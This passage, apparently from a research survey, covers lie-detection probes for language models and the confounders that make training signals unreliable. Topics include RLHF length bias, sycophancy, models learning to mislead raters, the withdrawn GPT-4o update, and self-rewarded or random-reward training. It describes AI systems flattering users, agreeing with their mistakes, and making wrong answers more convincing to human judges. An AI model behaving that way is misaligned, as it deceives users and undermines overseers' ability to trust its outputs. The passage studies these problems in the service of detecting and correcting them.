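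Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on the original models, which the researchers had instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. Guessing gives 0.5. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They describe the problem as circular, since proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some setting.

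von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoided part of this difficulty with a different definition. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This labels role-play as lying by decree, which they justify on the ground that users see the same falsehood either way. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

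Most earlier probes seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But all the false answers followed a persona instruction and all the true ones followed the ordinary instruction. A probe could score perfectly by recognising the instruction, much as the COVID-19 detectors could recognise where an X-ray came from. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same persona instruction, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, though two others hardly changed.

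They suspected that some probes were detecting obedience, because a model that lies is usually breaking an instruction to be honest. To test this, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.96 here but ranked every pair the wrong way round in another test.

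The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. The probe scored 0.98 on the personas, which were not in its training data. It also scored perfectly on their three tests for confounders, but this was expected because they had designed the training data with those confounders in mind.

Even a reliable detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A probe may also stop working as a conversation goes on. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model may represent a statement as factual at the beginning and as non-factual by the end, particularly if the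 conversation is about the statement's topic.

Von Klinski and colleagues expect to find more confounders. They tested a probe developed by Cooney and colleagues, which reads a model's activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?" On the newer model Gemma 4, the probe passed all three tests almost perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same persona instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues do not know what it was tracking.

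## Language models trained on human approval

Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the assistant to produce more answers like the chosen ones. Developers can reward correctness directly when a machine can check the answers, but most requests have no answer key. For those requests, some developers use the model's own votes as the reward, but most rely on people. A rater's choice is a proxy label for quality, and anything other than quality that sways the rater is a possible confounder.

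### From choices to a score

A reward model reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that connects these numbers to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

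Suppose a user asks about a poem and names the wrong poet. One answer accepts the mistake and scores 2, while the other corrects it and scores 1. The formula then gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the correction. Training adjusts the scores to lower this loss over many comparisons, and the loss does not depend on who wrote the poem.

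The language model, written $\pi$, then learns to raise the score. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the one-point advantage in the example multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 7.4. If a model chose between only these two answers and went along with the mistake 20% of the time before training, it would do so 65% of the time afterward.

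Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's own answers. A model that almost never agrees with a particular mistake will therefore change little.

### Longer answers

Length was one of the first confounders that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on three sets of comparisons. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length before and after training. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. For the win rates below, other language models compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before RLHF.

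| Source of the comparisons | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatically generated | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain the success of the model trained with the length-only reward. In the first dataset, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens (words or parts of words) and won 48% of the time. The model trained with the length-only reward won 56% of the time with answers that averaged 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become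 more descriptive to write more.

Human raters only slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them 55.7% of the time. But the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. The model learned little from most of the comparisons, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the choice, the model's accuracy on the human comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Balancing worked much better on the upvote data, where it led to shorter answers that beat those from standard training 57% of the time.

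### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

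To test whether raters encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the results to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

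Users are often right, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

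| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery, because much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still learn from such data that agreement is good in general, a shortcut that works whenever the user is right. Training data is only one source of the problem. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

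Raters may also approve a false claim because they believe it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own requests, fits this conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. For these questions, they then generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The more answers they generated, the more often the one they kept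 endorsed the mistake. On the other questions, the same selection made endorsement less common.

### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters cannot tell which answer is right, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 readers had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct judgements.

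| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase means the wrong answers became more convincing. After RLHF, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

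In a control run, Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because the training reward was whether a program passed its two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The models were also small by today's standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The researchers could measure the effect, rather than mistake the rise in approval for progress, because three to five people without a time limit had settled the reading answers and the programs came with 34 tests on average.

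### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but the company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

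The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the earlier version.

The trial with users was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the answers. Testing a model at a second hospital is a weak check for the same reason if that hospital labels X-rays with the same software as the first. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but a user who never learns that advice was wrong may stay satisfied with it.

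### Causal reward models

If raters' choices reflect both quality and something irrelevant, one could train the reward model to ignore the irrelevant part. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call the result a causal reward model. Let $Z$ be the feature to ignore, such as length, and let $T(z)$ be the request and answer as they would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$. The reward should then satisfy

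$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

Changing an answer's length while holding fixed everything that length does not affect should leave its reward unchanged. Researchers rarely have pairs of answers that differ in this way, because it is hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. Wang and colleagues therefore impose a weaker condition, that the reward be statistically independent of length. They sort the answers into bins by length and add a penalty when the distribution of rewards differs between bins. In a conditional version, they make this comparison separately for the answers that raters preferred and those that raters rejected.

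To test the method, they planted a bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected one otherwise. After standard training, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of test questions. The figure fell to 62.64% with the basic causal reward model and 19.78% with the conditional one. In the published template, the user suggests the correct answer, so the experiment tested whether the model would drop a phrase more than whether it would stop endorsing errors.

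The method can also remove too much. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on judging whether film reviews were positive. The conditional version reduced the bias from mentions of music, but it lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74.0% to 55.7%. The basic version raised that accuracy to 88.4% but reduced the bias less.

Someone still has to name the feature to ignore. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by splitting the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computing the score from only one. A second predictor learns to recover the raters' choices from the other part, while training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. A third component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that neither part can end up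 carrying no information.

They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to both kinds at random in the test set. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 points for theirs. This is encouraging, but it is not obvious why the training objective would keep the phrase out of the part that determines the score, since the phrase does predict the raters' choices.

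### When length is useful

A planted phrase adds nothing to an answer, so a reward model can ignore it without becoming less accurate. Length is harder to handle because a longer answer may include a missing step or a necessary warning. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate when it reflects more information. If longer answers are better on average, a reward with the same distribution at every length must underrate some of them.

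Researchers cannot tell from the raters' choices alone how much of the preference for length is justified. Suppose that every answer in a dataset uses exactly 20 words for each relevant fact. Let $f$ be the number of facts and $w = 20f$ the number of words. One reward model scores an answer by $f$ and another by $w/20$. The two scores are equal for each answer in the dataset, so the models predict the same probability for every comparison and have the same loss, however many comparisons the researchers collect. The scores differ only for answers that depart from 20 words per fact. For example, adding 100 words of padding to an answer leaves the first model's score unchanged and raises the second's by five points.

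Real answers are less uniform, so researchers could try to estimate the two effects separately. But they would first have to count the relevant facts and check that they were true, and a record of choices does not contain that information. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data cannot fully separate spurious features from relevant ones without further evidence, such as interventions or correct labels. For length, researchers could show raters the same answer with and without padding. The same experiment for confidence or agreement would require someone who knew whether the answer was true.

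### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues also found that a penalty on one bias can increase another. In May 2026 they reported training a small Llama model with a standard reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. They used four random seeds for each penalty size.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
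| AUC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, RLHF had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers attribute this to the length penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models tending to score confident-sounding answers higher. The experiment does not rule out that shorter answers also left less room to work out the facts. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

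A length penalty could still favour sycophantic answers in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others.

The usual tests of a repaired reward model can miss such effects because they use a fixed collection of answers. Once a language model trains on the repaired reward, it produces different answers, in which the links between length, confidence and quality may have changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the tests can miss these changes even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the collection. Their proof uses one repaired reward model, one collection and four starting models. The test scores are identical in all four cases, but depending on the starting model, training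 leads to a real improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a new bias without improvement, or a loss of quality from overcorrection.

They also retested a published correction for length on real reward models. Across a whole benchmark, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original correlation.

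None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. They recommend using the repaired reward to train a model or select among its answers, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results. They could detect the fall in accuracy because their factual questions had an answer key. For requests without one, developers could still measure length and confidence directly, but they would need another way to judge whether the answers had become less correct.

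## Language models trained on their own majority vote

When a program can check the answers, developers need neither raters nor a reward model. The usual example is a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer, where a short program compares the model's final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It still requires an answer key, and in 2025 several groups tried to do without one by rewarding the model when its answers agreed with each other.

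### One problem, two votes

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a model's responses to the same problem with one another. The model writes a group of responses, response $j$ receives the reward $r_j$, and the algorithm computes its advantage

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

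*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, changes only the reward. The most common answer in a group of responses becomes the label, and every response that matches it gets a reward of 1. Since this requires no answer key, the model can train on the same test questions it will be evaluated on.

Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the problem is to find its original price. The right answer is £100. Adding 20% to £80 gives the tempting wrong answer £96, and taking off another 20% gives £64. The table shows two possible sets of 16 responses and the advantage each response would receive.

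| | Responses | Advantage with answer key | Advantage with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority right** | | | |
| £100 | 10 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| £96 | 4 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| £64 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| **Majority wrong** | | | |
| £96 | 9 | −0.67 | +0.88 |
| £100 | 5 | +1.48 | −1.13 |
| £64 | 2 | −0.67 | −1.13 |

In the first case, the vote has the same effect as the answer key would have had. In the second, it reinforces the method of adding 20% and discourages the five responses that got the problem right. If the model were trained only on this second problem, the next vote would probably be more lopsided, and the average reward would rise as the model got worse.

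In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a vote can go wrong. The model may usually answer £100 and have produced nine votes for £96 by bad luck, in which case more samples would help. But if £96 is the model's most likely answer, more samples only make the wrong label more certain. They note that this second kind of error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, and their method addresses the first.

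### Rewarding confidence

Another approach does not compare answers at all. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the reward is the model's self-certainty, a measure of how far its predictions are from an even spread over all possible next tokens. For a response of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \ln\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

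where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 90–10 prediction 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction 1.61. GRPO then compares the scores within each group and reinforces the more confident responses. This could work if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. A confidently wrong response earns just as much as a confidently right one.

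### Gains and collapses

The early results were strong. *TTRL* used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra training in mathematics, and MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Training raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2%. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate on average than the original majority vote, which was the source of its labels. *TTRL* reports results close to those of training on the true answers.

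Smaller models did less well. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 in the same way and measured their accuracy on MATH-500.

| Parameters | Before training | Answer key | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 57.4% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 59.6% |
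| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% |

Early in training, the smallest model's groups of responses often contained no correct answer, so the vote could only choose among wrong ones. Roy and colleagues prevented the collapse by starting with easy problems and ignoring any problem on which no two responses agreed. With these changes, the model scored 32.8%, almost as high as when it was trained with the answer key.

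A model's score before training poorly predicts whether it will collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 3.8% on MATH-500 and gained about 50 points. It could already solve 55% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so its low initial score on MATH-500 probably reflected how it presented its answers more than its ability. Self-certainty was less reliable on GSM8K, where it reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.3% to 26.6%.

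In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained for longer and covered more subjects, testing Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles such as finding the largest island in a grid. Majority voting gave lasting improvements only for a mathematics-specialised Qwen model, and only on mathematics and science. The general Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. Training with self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

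This can happen because a model that answers "0" to every problem always matches its own majority vote and so earns the maximum reward. CycleGAN's reconstruction loss had a similar weakness, since a translator could satisfy it without producing a correct map.

Rahman and colleagues found that a model's failure was easier to predict from whether its written reasoning supported its final answers, as judged by another language model, than from how varied its responses were. The Llama model gave more varied responses than Qwen but learned less. Llama often reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them, which suggests that it was memorising answers.

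They then tried to repair a small Llama model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. The model then learned from its own majority vote. It did not when it was trained on the same mathematical text but with only final solutions in place of the reasoning. Training without an answer key may therefore first require many checked solutions, because the final answers in the worked examples had all passed a check.

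### Why wrong votes can do little harm

The coat example makes it hard to see how a model could surpass its own vote. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang argue that it is a mistake to look at one problem at a time. A training step combines the updates from a batch of problems, all of which change the same parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

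The harm from wrong labels therefore depends on whether their errors add up. Each wrong label can be treated as a vector of length 1 that pulls the update off course. The sum of 76 such vectors has a typical length of $\sqrt{76}$, or about 9, if their directions are unrelated, and a length of 76 if they all point the same way. The useful part of the updates shares a direction, so it grows in proportion to the number of problems and soon outweighs unrelated errors.

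Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 256 problems per batch and 16 responses to each. In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

They also compared several rewards on the same responses from a smaller model. The last column estimates the cosine of the angle between the average update from each reward and the one from the answer key. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means that the update points away from it. (Estimates can come out slightly above 1 through sampling error.)

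| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.90 |
| Length of response | Not applicable | −0.42 |

"Flipped by length" means that the researchers marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. This produced as many errors as random flipping, but the errors ruined the update because they shared a pattern. A wrong vote on the coat problem would therefore do little damage if the model's other mistakes were unrelated to it. But if the model added the percentage back on every discount problem, the errors would reinforce one another, and training on the vote would teach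 the model a shortcut.

The theory describes single updates better than whole training runs. After 20 steps, training on votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on the answer key raised it to 84.5%. In an earlier comparison, doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues ran full training only briefly and on one model, so their results do not conflict with a collapse after 500 steps. They expect voting to fail where many problems share a misconception or where the same problems recur often.

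To make the votes more trustworthy, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict criteria and also uses some answers as negative examples. This should help when the vote is close, but it can't help with an error that nearly all of the responses share.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, replace the majority vote with a reward from a second model, based on how predictable each response is under that model. The first model can no longer earn a reward just by agreeing with itself. However, two models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, and a predictable response may be wrong.

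### Random rewards

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported an experiment in *Spurious Rewards* that cast doubt on much of this work. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, with a series of progressively worse rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
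| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about whether a response is mathematically correct. Starting with a model whose responses are mostly correct would not help, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, and the penalised responses are as likely to be correct as the rewarded ones.

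The gains also depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with such rewards. The researchers then tried *TTRL* on a range of models and found the same pattern, with large gains for Qwen and often none for the others. *TTRL*'s 27.1-point gain on MATH-500 had come from the same model as the coin-toss experiment. Without that experiment for comparison, readers would probably have credited the whole gain to the majority vote.

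The confounder was something the model had acquired in its earlier training. It raised the score under almost any reward, so researchers mistook higher scores for evidence that the reward worked. They disagreed about what the confounder was.

### Habits or memory

Shao and colleagues proposed that training had strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's useful habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its responses.

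They pointed to clipping, a detail of GRPO, to explain how a coin toss could do this. Clipping limits how far an update can change a token's probability, often to 20% either way. Beyond the limit, the algorithm ignores rewards that would push the probability further but still acts on those that would bring it back. On average, random rewards therefore push a token down if its probability has risen too far and up if it has fallen too far. But a token that starts at 85% cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so it gets only the upward push. Random rewards can thus make a model's common choices more common.

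Several of their tests support this account:

- With clipping turned off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and the results varied widely between runs.
- Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 8.2%.
- When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared.

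In a counterpart to the third test, Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if the answers contained no Python, and the model improved on MATH-500 as much as before. Code therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and they presented it as a case study of one habit among several.

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered contamination as a simpler explanation, meaning that the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. They gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. These results are strong evidence of contamination.

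Contamination alone does not prove that random rewards worked by helping the model recall memorised answers, so Wu and colleagues trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, which shrank as the problems got longer, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

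However, the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were long calculations rather than competition questions, and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses because the answers had many decimal places. The model was also less sure of its next token on these problems, so the clipping effect would have been weaker even if memorisation played no part. The experiment rules out the idea that random rewards help a strong model with every kind of mathematics, but it separates the effects of memory and habit less clearly.

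In Shao and colleagues' own results on the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions were newer than the models, rewards other than the correct answer changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. That fits contamination, but AIME is also much harder than MATH-500.

Part of the gain may have come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format made the untrained Qwen models much worse at MATH-500, and that much of the apparent improvement only returned them to the level they reached without that format. Shao and colleagues noticed that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise the score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training.

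Later work has complicated both main accounts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, though it does make responses less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models, which contamination of Qwen cannot explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on strings of random tokens in place of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The strings contained no question the model could have memorised, so this favours the view that random rewards can strengthen a habit that the prompt brings out.

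According to the October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers*, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. There is less dispute that tests of a new training method need a random-reward control, more than one family of models, and questions newer than the models. In the February 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving their capability. Gorbett and Shirazi included a random-reward control, using an untrained second model as the judge. With that judge, their trained model beat the original in 55.8% of comparisons, while with real judges it won between 59.2% and about 71%.

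### JURY-RL

If a vote cannot establish that an answer is correct, it can still suggest which answer to check. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, combine voting with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. For each problem, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and searches for a proof.
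3. If Lean accepts a proof, the responses that gave this answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.
4. If no proof succeeds, the method stops trusting the majority and divides a small reward among the remaining answers according to how common they are.

In the second coat example, Lean should reject any proof that the original price was £96. The rule in step 4 would then give advantages of about −0.03 to £96, +0.99 to £100 and −2.35 to £64. The majority answer, £96, loses its reward but is barely penalised, and the runner-up, £100, is reinforced. In this example £100 is correct, but the same rule reinforces a mistake whenever the runner-up is wrong, including when the majority was right and the software failed to find a proof.

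The researchers trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks, which also covered programming and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | JURY-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

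JURY-RL roughly matched training with the answer key, and its accuracy rose steadily while that of self-certainty collapsed. Its advantage over majority voting is less certain because of another comparison, which tested a version that rewards the majority answer even when the proof fails. As the formula is written, this version is identical to ordinary majority voting, since the majority answer earns 1 either way. Yet it scored 28.3 on the smallest model and 34.2 on the largest, while ordinary voting scored 32.6 and 41.4. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reinforcement of unproven answers, but ordinary voting reinforces those too. Either the two versions differed in some other way, or results vary a good deal between runs. The gaps between them on both models are larger than JURY-RL's lead over voting, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

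The proof step also makes errors. In a comparison with the true answers, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct ones. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of those it accepted were right. The proof step's errors came mainly from the stages before the proof check, such as the translation into formal language. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but if the translation has changed the problem, the model may earn a reward for a wrong answer to the original question.

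## Games and machine-checked proofs, where the information is explicit

Board games avoid most of the difficulties described so far. A position in Go or chess contains everything that determines the best move, the rules define who has won, and a program can generate new positions by playing against itself. Formal mathematics has a similar advantage, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Learning programs still fail in such settings, but researchers can prove that a program has failed.

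### Learning by self-play

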